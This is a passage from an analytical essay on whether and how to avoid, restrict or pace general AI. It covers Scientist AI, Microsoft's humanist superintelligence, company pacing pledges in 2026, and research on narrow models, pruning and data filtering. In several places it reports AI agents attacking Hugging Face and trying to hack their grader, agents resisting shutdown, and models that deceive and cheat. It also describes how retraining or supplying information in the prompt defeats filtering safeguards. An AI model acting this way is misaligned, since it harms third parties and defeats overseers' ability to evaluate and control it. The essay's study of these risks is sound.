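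A rough calculation can compare the lives lost by delaying AGI with the lives AGI puts at risk. If AGI would prevent a quarter of the world's 60 million or so yearly deaths, a ten-year delay would mean 150 million deaths that AGI could have prevented. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill more than 8 billion people, so the delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about two percentage points. If AGI would prevent every death from its first day, the threshold would be about seven points. Counting future generations strengthens the case for delay. Researchers might not use the time well, though, in which case the delay would reduce the risk by less.

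A quarter is probably too high for the first years. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI may speed up drug discovery but note that clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want people to ask how to make testing faster, for example through computer simulation, rather than treat slow trials as the end of the discussion. Until testing gets faster, a pause in AGI development would cause fewer deaths than the number of promising compounds suggests. Narrow medical systems could also keep improving during a pause.

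Advanced AI might also protect people from other dangers. Bostrom observes that the technologies behind the gravest risks can also reduce risks, as biotechnology could produce either a deadly new virus or the vaccine against it. A long delay would leave people exposed to any dangers AGI could have removed. If those dangers had a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, waiting twenty years would add about two percentage points of risk, so the delay would reduce overall risk only if it lowered the risk from AGI by more than that.

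Bostrom lists superintelligent machines among the greatest risks, though, so this is not a simple argument for speed. Advocates of narrow tools can also answer that designing a vaccine or spotting a new virus is a fairly well-defined job that suits narrow systems. Their answer is weaker for dangers nobody has foreseen, because no one can train a narrow system for an undefined problem.

### Treating general AI as a normal technology

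Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose drastic limits on AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies while people remained in control. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

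Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects of AI to take decades. Researchers first have to invent a new method, then companies have to turn it into products, and organisations have to adopt the products and change how they work. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. Like Tegmark, they want AI to remain a tool under human control, but they think this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They argue that if they are right about AI, measures designed to stop superintelligence would make matters much worse.

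Slow adoption does not protect anyone from criminals, who can use a new model the day it comes out. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up, concedes this and bases its answer on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. It rejects nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous models out of most people's hands, because that approach relies on a single barrier. Limits on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent, the paper argues, since its core techniques are well known and freely available models are only months behind the best. Governments would have to license models and restrict open-weight ones, and a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could make those controls ineffective.

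They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Hospitals, schools and power companies would use AI to find their own security flaws before attackers did, and more organisations would pay outsiders to report flaws. To guard against biological attacks, companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders better, and authorities would track dangerous materials. These defences work whether or not the attacker uses AI.

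Advocates of restraint can counter that chips are a bottleneck. Leading training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips, which are hard to hide and come from few suppliers. This makes it more feasible to limit the next generation of models than to recall the present one. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such limits provide a lead of only a few months. That fairly describes export controls, which leave rivals free to build, but under an agreement to stop at the frontier, no developer would be ahead for others to copy.

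There is also little evidence that resilience works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested", although some, such as plans for responding to cyberattacks, are fairly mature. It is uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is poor at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. Resilience also helps only if people survive the first failure and keep enough control to repair the damage.

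By November 2026, the two were expecting fast progress in AI itself. *The missing quadrant*, which they wrote with Rishi Bommasani, announced a research organisation called STABL and placed it on a chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the human and organisational bottlenecks that slow its effects. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI chief executives in the corner with high scores for power and low scores for bottlenecks. They put some of the industry's fiercest critics there too, because they focus on slowing the growth of AI's abilities. The opposite corner contains people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want to mould AI to fit them.

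STABL itself gives weight to both AI's power and the bottlenecks. It calls AI a "transformative general-purpose technology", predicts that highly capable models will remain widely available, and urges institutions to reform themselves to cope. It describes resilience as the most neglected defence and alignment as only one of many. It also concedes that slowing change "can buy valuable time". A critic could argue from this that if institutions adapt slowly and AI improves quickly, the gap is a reason to slow AI as well as to speed up institutional reform.

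The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes the normal-technology view more directly in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It rejects six claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control AI well enough without aligning it. Much of the disagreement is about AI research. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise around a new model, but the company that trained the model can start using it to develop the next one the same day, so slow adoption elsewhere would do little to delay progress in AI research.

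### Whether there is anything to ban

Other sceptics think the campaign against superintelligence has no real target. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence, that nobody knows how to, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) trace the debate to 1990s science fiction in *AI as Social Technology*. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that the term "AI" refers to any coherent set of technologies. If these critics are right, a ban on superintelligence would forbid something nobody can make, and courts would struggle to decide what a law against "AI" covered.

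The results of 2026 make it much harder to be confident that superintelligence is far away. A single general model, GPT-6 Astra, now does expert work in mathematics and hacking, which used to need separate specialists, though this falls short of outperforming people at everything. Newport offers no measurement to support his view that superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away".

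The sceptics' better evidence comes from open-ended tasks, which have no clear right answer. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on ones that are easy to check. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. These were first results, and the team plans to repeat the tests as models improve. They support the view that machines did not yet match people at everything in 2026, but give little indication of how long that will last.

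Regulators would have reason to act even if superintelligence were distant. Newport calls superintelligence a fairy tale, but he wants intervention because he thinks the pursuit of it already makes companies reckless. His example is an OpenAI experiment in the summer of 2026, in which AI agents with few restrictions attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He also argues that slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would not stop AI progress in general, because the systems that predict protein structures and drive cars have very little to do with large language models. The people who most fear superintelligence agree with him on this.

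Supporters of restraint also reply that banning something impossible does almost no harm. That is true of a law that forbids only superintelligence, but a limit on training compute would also stop ordinary general models that people want to use. People would lose those models even if superintelligence never came.

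## The case for keeping generality while limiting autonomy or pace

People who expect general-purpose AI to stay can still want limits on it. Some would build general systems that answer questions but do not act. Microsoft says it wants to focus its most advanced systems on particular fields, such as medicine. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower progress on general agents, though they still intend to build them.

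### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, would keep AI general but remove its autonomy. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025), he, Cohen and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world rather than act in it. They think the main danger is agency, which they define as the ability to pursue goals by acting on the world. In their account, a system's agency comes in degrees and depends on its intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals and what actions are open to it.

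The Scientist AI design combines a world model, which proposes theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. A language model learns to continue human text and then to give answers that people rate highly, whereas a Scientist AI would treat the text as something to explain. For example, if a hundred websites recommend a supplement, one theory is that it works and another is that its sellers wrote the websites.

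The system would not pick one theory and trust it. It would give each theory a probability and average over all of them:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

A hypothetical case shows why the averaging matters. An AI agent asks to delete some files. The Scientist AI assigns a 95% probability to the theory that the files are spare copies, in which case the chance of serious harm is 0.1%. It assigns 5% to the theory that they are a hospital's only records, in which case the chance is 90%. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would report a risk of 0.1% and let the agent proceed. The probability-weighted average is about 4.6%, so an operator who tolerates no more than 1% would block the deletion.

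Checking agents in this way is one of three uses that Bengio and colleagues propose. Another is helping human scientists, including by designing experiments. A system that can identify where its theories make different predictions can suggest the experiment that would best distinguish between them, without needing goals of its own. The third is helping researchers work out how to build superintelligence safely, which Bengio and colleagues think is too dangerous a job to give to agents.

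Bengio and colleagues argue that a Scientist AI would be safer than today's agents, which developers train by rewarding success or having them imitate people. Either method, they argue, can produce goals nobody intended. An agent may also come to resist shutdown, even if its assigned task is harmless, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. A Scientist AI would be scored only on how well it explains data, and nothing it did in the world could raise the score.

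A prediction can still affect events. A forecast that a candidate will lose an election may discourage her supporters from voting. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the system answer as if it did not exist, or as if nobody would see its answer. It then could not make a forecast come true by publishing it.

The Scientist AI paper argues that more computation should bring its proposed system closer to the correct probabilities, because they are the single best solution to its training objective. It cites evidence that current systems, by contrast, become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computation. But the guarantee is only asymptotic, meaning that the system approaches the correct probabilities as computation grows without limit. Any real system will be an approximation, and a clever agent might find the cases where a guardrail's approximation is wrong.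 The paper sets out a research plan and does not report a working system.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to carry out the plan with about $30 million in initial funding. He said at the time that it would first demonstrate the method, starting from open models, and then look for a government, donor or company to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. That order makes sense, but it leaves until last the hardest test, which is whether Scientist AI can be nearly as useful as agents. The case for it depends on the answer, which a small demonstration cannot provide.

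### Using a general system to train narrow ones

Bengio and colleagues also suggest that a Scientist AI could generate synthetic data (machine-written training examples) for narrow expert systems that lack dangerous skills. For example, a laboratory might have it write many worked problems about battery chemistry, with nothing about toxins, and train a small model only on those.

This method is attractive because the small model would never learn the dangerous material. Developers usually train a general model to refuse certain requests, but someone who obtains the weights can often undo that training. Adding knowledge the model never had is harder. The method would help less where the useful and harmful skills are nearly the same. For example, a model that predicts which molecules are poisonous can help a chemist avoid them or a poisoner choose one.

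This plan would suit people who accept general models in laboratories but don't want them available to everyone. It fits one of the three meanings of avoidance, which is training general models without releasing them. The public would get the narrow experts, while the general system used to train them would stay in the laboratory and need to be secured.

### Turning a good answerer into an agent

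One objection to limiting autonomy is that a system that answers every question well is already most of an agent. A user can ask which action would best achieve a goal, carry it out, describe the result and ask again. A short program can run that loop without the user.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that "bad actors" could make an unguarded agent this way, perhaps for military or commercial ends, and that humans could lose control as a result. They reply that the design is meant to prevent accidents, and that preventing misuse takes other measures. They propose using the Scientist AI to screen dangerous requests, securing access to the system, and passing laws against converting it into an agent.

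The reply has some merit, because an agent built on purpose is a different problem from one that emerges unnoticed during training, and removing the second would be a real gain. However, since people could still turn a Scientist AI into an agent, its safety depends heavily on who can use it. Thieves who copied the weights could run the loop without the screening. A well-meaning user could also cause an accident by giving the converted system a badly worded goal, which the paper lists as one way people could lose control of ordinary agents.

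Commercial pressure makes it more likely that a non-agentic system will be turned into an agent. Branwen's argument that agents beat tools applies here, since a company with an excellent question-answering system would have a strong reason to connect it to a browser. Bengio and colleagues accept that competition selects for more autonomous systems and see global coordination as the only way to escape that pressure. They hope a non-agentic system would make coordination easier, because countries that could get many of the benefits safely would give up less by going without agents.

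Their position therefore requires strict limits on how people use a general model, but not a ban on training one. It fits the third kind of avoidance, release with restrictions, and the most important restriction is on autonomy.

### Humanist superintelligence

In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". He wanted very capable systems that serve people, concentrate on specific problems and operate within limits, instead of a single system with unlimited scope and high autonomy. The month before, a revised agreement with OpenAI had freed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently.

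Suleyman's main example was medicine. In June 2025 Microsoft researchers had tested a diagnostic system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system started with a short description of each patient, then asked questions and ordered tests, each with a price, before making a diagnosis. Its best version was right in about 85% of cases, while 21 experienced doctors averaged 20%. The doctors worked without colleagues, reference books or search engines, so the comparison exaggerates the gap with ordinary practice. The cases were also unusually hard and included no healthy patients, so the test gives little evidence of how often the system would raise false alarms.

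The system was a program that directed a general-purpose language model to play a panel of doctors, with one role proposing diagnoses and another looking for evidence against them. It scored best when paired with OpenAI's o3. Microsoft had limited the task but left the underlying model as general as before.

That work came before the superintelligence team existed. In April 2026 Microsoft offered developers its own models for transcribing speech, generating voices and making images. These products are useful and have limited domains, but they do not test whether a system can be far better than people in medicine or energy research while remaining incapable elsewhere. Suleyman's list of goals also included an AI companion for everyone, which would need to talk about nearly anything.

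Humanist superintelligence is therefore a weaker commitment than its emphasis on particular domains suggests. Microsoft can still train and sell general models under it, provided the most advanced ones have limited tasks and autonomy. This is also a form of release with restrictions, which Microsoft itself chooses.

### How the companies came to call for a slower pace

The third approach tries to control how fast AI's breadth and autonomy grow, without directly restricting either. It gained support in 2026 because AI had begun to do much of the work of building AI. Developers call this recursive self-improvement when each model helps make a better one, and in its full form it would need no people.

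Anthropic wrote on 4 June that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It promised to help build the systems that a credible pause would need but gave no details. The day before, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should decide the rules, not companies acting alone. The two positions overlap, since a pause that binds every company needs a government to enforce it. That same month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

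*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by AI company employees, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signers include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the means to slow everyone down together.

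OpenAI's experimental agents then attacked Hugging Face. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI linked the attack to its plans for stronger monitoring and more secure research environments. It also had early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking under its own safety rules.

Dario Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. In January he had dismissed even a substantial slowdown as unworkable because authoritarian countries would carry on. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets unrelated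 to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei also explained how researchers could use the extra time. In 2023, when campaigners first asked for a pause, he thought the models were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, and that studying them would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. The models of 2026 can deceive and cheat, so researchers can experiment on these behaviours directly. He believes that an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

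His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

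Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei borrowed the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they regulate. Such on-site supervision could provide the checks that an agreement between rivals needs.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said they agreed. President Trump did not agree, and he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*.

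By the end of the month, Trump had nevertheless signed a safety accord with six companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and lists internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Audits and board oversight can show outsiders how carefully a company is working, but they do not by themselves slow it down.

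### What the companies have done since

Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. OpenAI began a similar arrangement that month. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups, including METR, and sets rules for secure on-site work, disputes and publication.

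On 30 November Amodei announced two delays. Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not ready. After training each model that advanced the frontier, it would also wait 14 days before using that model to make future ones more capable, though Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times reports that the first delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in Anthropic's internal systems.

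*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison is a good way to judge how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its rivals, but not how much it improves safety, because Amodei's own estimate of a useful delay was a year or two.

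The waiting period is also small, but its effect depends on how fast self-improvement becomes. Suppose a model's first successor takes 120 days to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before.

| Wait before each model can help build the next | Time to build six successors |
|---|---|
| None | 236 days |
| 14 days | 320 days |
| 60 days | 596 days |
| 90 days | 776 days |

With no wait, the developer could fit any number of further generations into the next four days. With a 14-day wait, each generation takes at least 14 days, which supports Amodei's point that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor at once. The table overstates the policy's effect because it assumes that research stops during the wait. In practice, people and older models can continue the research, and only the newest model is barred from it.

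Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds the offer absurd. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changes the 50 to 85. He supposes that Claude would reach the level he fears after six more generations, and six 14-day waits total only 84 days.

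In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he values its benefits, and he thinks people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. He and Häggström therefore disagree mainly about how close catastrophe is and how well anyone can see it coming, which two more weeks per model will not settle.

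Other critics distrust Anthropic's role in setting the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to regulate it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front so that others copy its safety practices. He argues that this also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, which isn't worth it if the practices are inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. He also concedes that a company can set an example without being in the lead, which weakens the argument for leading.

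OpenAI made a different proposal on the same day as Amodei. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits would rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. An AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports that OpenAI would judge a model's progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and that it has not set the first threshold. The summary also reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety.

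A capability cap is closer than a waiting period to what Aguirre wants, because a model that cannot pass the test does not advance. But OpenAI expects the cap to move and says that building smarter AI is imperative.

Pacing thus involves two kinds of avoidance, both temporary. A company that delays pre-training puts off training its next general model. A company that holds back a release, as Anthropic has also done recently, trains a model without selling it, and Patel's complaint about secret models applies to that. The 14-day wait is unusual because it restricts the developer itself, in the task most likely to make the next model arrive sooner.

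## Whether strong narrow systems can be built without general ones

Developers can build a specialised tool by training it from scratch on data from a single field, as they do for weather forecasting, or by adapting a general model to that field. Only training from scratch would let a society avoid general models altogether. People who want to do without general models, rather than just slow their development, therefore need to know how good a tool trained from scratch can be.

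Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried both routes with small networks. Tegmark is the FLI president who campaigns for tool AI, and some of the results are awkward for his cause. The researchers note that the best models at maths and coding can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. Developers who want a specialist usually fine-tune one of these general models instead of training a new one. The researchers asked whether this is necessary or merely convenient.

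### A skill that networks could not learn alone

The first experiment uses an artificial parity task. A network receives a string of ones and zeros and has to report whether certain positions contain an odd or even number of ones. It has to learn from examples which positions matter.

For example, a network might receive the string 1 0 1 1 0 1, along with a few extra digits that indicate which of two simple subtasks are switched on. Subtask A is to count the ones in positions 1 and 4, and subtask B is to count the ones in positions 2 and 6. When both are on, the network has to count the ones in all four positions.

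| Switched on | Positions that count | Digits there | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4 | 1, 1 | 0 (even) |
| B | 2, 6 | 0, 1 | 1 (odd) |
| A and B | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 (odd) |

A network that has learned A and B can use their answers to solve the combined task, so it checks two digits instead of four. Here the answers are 0 and 1, which contain a single one, so the total is odd.

Michaud and colleagues used strings of 64 digits and four subtasks with four positions each, so the composite task covered 16 positions. They trained 40 networks, each from a different random start, on an equal mixture of the four subtasks and the composite task. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, and they typically needed no more than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within 2 billion examples, even though they saw far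 more composite examples than the successful networks did.

The difference arises partly because there are 635,376 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that computes parity from only 15 of the 16 correct positions also does no better than guessing, because the missing digit is as likely to be a one as a zero. Training works by making small improvements to a score, and here almost no small change improves it. With the subtasks in the mixture, a network can learn four manageable counts and then combine their answers.

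The researchers think the first layer of neurons does the simple counts and the next layer combines them. Their results with shallower networks fit this explanation. Of 40 networks with only one such layer, 19 learned the composite task, and those 19 took much longer.

Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived", and it is extreme because it gives no partial credit, whereas most real jobs do. A weather model that gets the pressure right and the humidity wrong still scores better than one that gets both wrong, so training can improve the model from the start. The researchers also point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a huge body of text.

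The successful networks also needed only the four skills that made up the composite task, which is much less breadth than "general" implies. A developer who knows which simple skills a job depends on could teach only those. Listing them is hard for a job like programming, because someone who writes software for a clinic uses ordinary language, arithmetic and some knowledge of clinics. Training on nearly everything saves the developer from having to make the list.

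### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

A developer who needs broad training to produce a skill might still extract the skill afterwards and discard the rest. One method is pruning, which removes parts of a trained network. Another is distillation, which trains a smaller "student" network to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pruning would be easy if each skill had its own neurons, because the developer could delete all the other neurons.

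Michaud and colleagues found that skills often overlap within a network. They trained small networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks. They then deleted as many neurons as they could, starting with those that mattered least to one family, while still being able to restore that family with a little retraining. They could often recover part of the other family too, though the overlap varied a lot between networks. When they first trained the networks further with a penalty that pushes the weights of whole neurons towards zero, they could delete more neurons and could not recover the unwanted family at all.

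The next experiment used handwritten digits. The goal was to turn a network that recognises all ten digits into a smaller one that recognises only the even ones. Pruned networks reached 97% accuracy with fewer training examples than networks that were distilled or trained from scratch. The pruned networks could also be smaller, since the other methods did not reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

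For the language test, the researchers wanted a small model that predicts Python code well. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general Meta model with about a billion weights, and retrained what was left on Python files. For a given model size and amount of Python data, this easily beat training a new model from scratch or distilling one from a larger Llama.

That comparison leaves out the resources Meta had already used to train Llama. The pruned network also started with trained weights, while the distilled one started with random weights. Distillation works better when the student has already had some training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models using as few as 1,000 examples from leading models. So the Python result is good evidence that an existing general model is worth using, but weaker evidence that pruning is the best way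 to use it.

The researchers also found that, after a moderate amount of retraining, removing parts of Llama at random worked about as well as removing the parts they estimated contributed least to predicting Python. Llama does not seem to keep Python in a separate set of neurons, though their simple pruning strategy may have missed one, and they say a more sophisticated strategy might separate skills better. They also mention related work that steers different skills into different parts of the network during training, so that a developer can cut one out later.

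For anyone who wants narrow AI for safety, the study's main gap is that the researchers did not measure what else the pruned digit and Python models could do. A smaller model is not necessarily a narrower one. *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (2025) reports such measurements for a different pruning method. On one group of specialist tests, this method lowered a Llama model's average score from 59.8 to 53.2, while three rival methods lowered it to 34.5 or less. On tests of general ability, the paper's method lowered the score from 64.1 to 51.4, so the model lost some breadth but was still general.

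Michaud and colleagues end with two possible accounts of what a general model is. It may be a large collection of separate skills, in which case developers should eventually be able to extract the ones they want. Or its competence may come from a single method that it applies to everything, in which case a narrow system as strong as a general one could be very hard to build. Their experiments don't settle which account is right. The overlap between skills makes extraction harder, but the penalty's success in the parity networks suggests that extraction is sometimes possible.

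### Taking away a skill instead of keeping one

A less ambitious plan is to remove one dangerous subject, such as parts of virology, and keep everything else. Data filtering keeps the material out of the training text. Unlearning trains the finished model further so that it can no longer make sense of the material.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep models from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving their knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. They trained a small classifier to use context to mark medical tokens, so that "virus" could stay in a passage about computer security. They then trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights, either removing whole medical documents from the training data or hiding only the marked tokens.

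Hiding tokens worked better than dropping whole documents. The largest model trained with hidden tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model that had used one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents dropped, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Performance fell slightly in biology and hardly at all in more distant subjects. Filtering became more effective as the models got larger, which is encouraging, but the largest had only 1.8 billion weights, which is tiny by the standards of leading systems.

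To test how long the lack of medical knowledge would last, Rathi and Radford retrained the models on medical text until they matched an unfiltered one. A model treated with RMU, a leading unlearning method, needed 13 times fewer tokens to catch up than one trained without the medical tokens. This is probably because unlearning mostly blocks access to knowledge that is still in the weights, while a filtered model has to learn it from scratch.

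In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens and filtered out biology documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a classifier checked some of them again. Filtering used less than 1% of the total computation, and the researchers saw no damage to unrelated skills. The models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, while earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred steps.

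That is a big improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of the original training, and an attacker with more text and a bigger budget might still get the knowledge back. An easier way around the filter is to supply the dangerous information in the prompt, as a search tool might, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could use it. Another safeguard helped against this, but nothing they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

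Filtering therefore removes facts more thoroughly than the ability to use them. It also leaves a general model with a gap in its knowledge, which may be what a developer of open-weight models needs, but the model is still far from narrow. To get a model that could only program, a developer would have to filter out nearly everything except code. If programming depends on simpler skills learned from other data, as the composite task depended on its subtasks, this filtering would make the model worse at programming too.

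### How specialists compare with general models

These experiments all used models far smaller than the leading ones. The systems people use give better evidence of how far training on a single field can go, which varies by field.

Google DeepMind's FGN forecasts weather worldwide, including the paths of hurricanes and other tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares it with the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble, a set of simulations that start from slightly different conditions. In about 90% of 41 storms from 2025, FGN gave the storm's actual location a higher probability than the ensemble did. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), which introduced FGN, found that the model's three-day forecasts of a cyclone's path were about as accurate as two-day forecasts from GenCast, DeepMind's earlier model.

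FGN is worse at predicting a storm's strength. Both FGN and GenCast underestimate the wind, while the physics-based ensemble stays within 10% on average. ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that developers use to train such models, underestimates the wind even more, so having plenty of data did not make up for a flaw in it.

Some breadth helps even within weather. In *TC-Next*, Wang and Chen (2026) trained a cyclone model on satellite images and the output of GraphCast, an AI model of worldwide weather. Without retraining it, they later gave it the ordinary weather maps from Google's WeatherNext Cyclones. According to *TCBench* (2026), Google had built records of past cyclones into that model to improve its storm forecasts. Even so, over the 2025 western Pacific season, TC-Next had a lower average error for storm intensity than WeatherNext Cyclones' own specialised tracker at every interval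 from 6 to 24 hours. A worldwide weather model supported a specialised cyclone model, much as the simple counts supported the composite task, but neither model had to learn about subjects unrelated to weather.

AlphaFold 2 scored a median of about 92 out of 100 in the 2020 round of CASP, a contest in which entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. It learned from roughly 170,000 known structures and a large collection of protein sequences, without a general language model. Boltz-2, a newer specialized model that MIT researchers and their partners released in 2025, also estimates how strongly a potential drug binds to its target. Its developers report accuracy close to that of physics simulations that take about a thousand times as long. There is no comparable score for a language model working without such tools. A general model that needs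 a structure can run one of these specialized models.

Waymo's researchers studied 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver, up to January 2025. They counted 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same places. No general model drives on public roads at that scale, so the specialist leads. But Waymo's software is no longer purely specialist, because it now includes a component for interpreting unusual scenes that the company trained using Gemini, Google's general model. Michaud and colleagues are probably right that a car can learn to drive without reading the internet, but Waymo evidently found that some knowledge from the internet helps.

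**Medicine.** Two studies from June 2026 compared OpenEvidence, a specialised tool that many American doctors use, with general models and reached opposite conclusions (Spichak 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone gave the same questions to three general models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two clinical tools (OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI). On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the best general model scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4% (EMARKETER, *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*). The gap was larger on HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations, where GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%.

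In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer wrote that the first version of the study had "fundamental flaws". One objection was that the general models might have been trained on the test answers. The researchers then added 100 questions based on ones physicians had asked, and had three of 12 doctors rate each answer without knowing which system had written it. The doctors again rated the general models' answers higher. OpenEvidence accused the researchers of not disclosing a conflict of interest, but the researchers stood by their work and their disclosures.

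In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 doctors compared pairs of answers to 620 questions from OpenEvidence's own users. The doctors preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on all five qualities they judged. For accuracy, its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 25 percentage points. It also led by 14 points on HealthBench questions.

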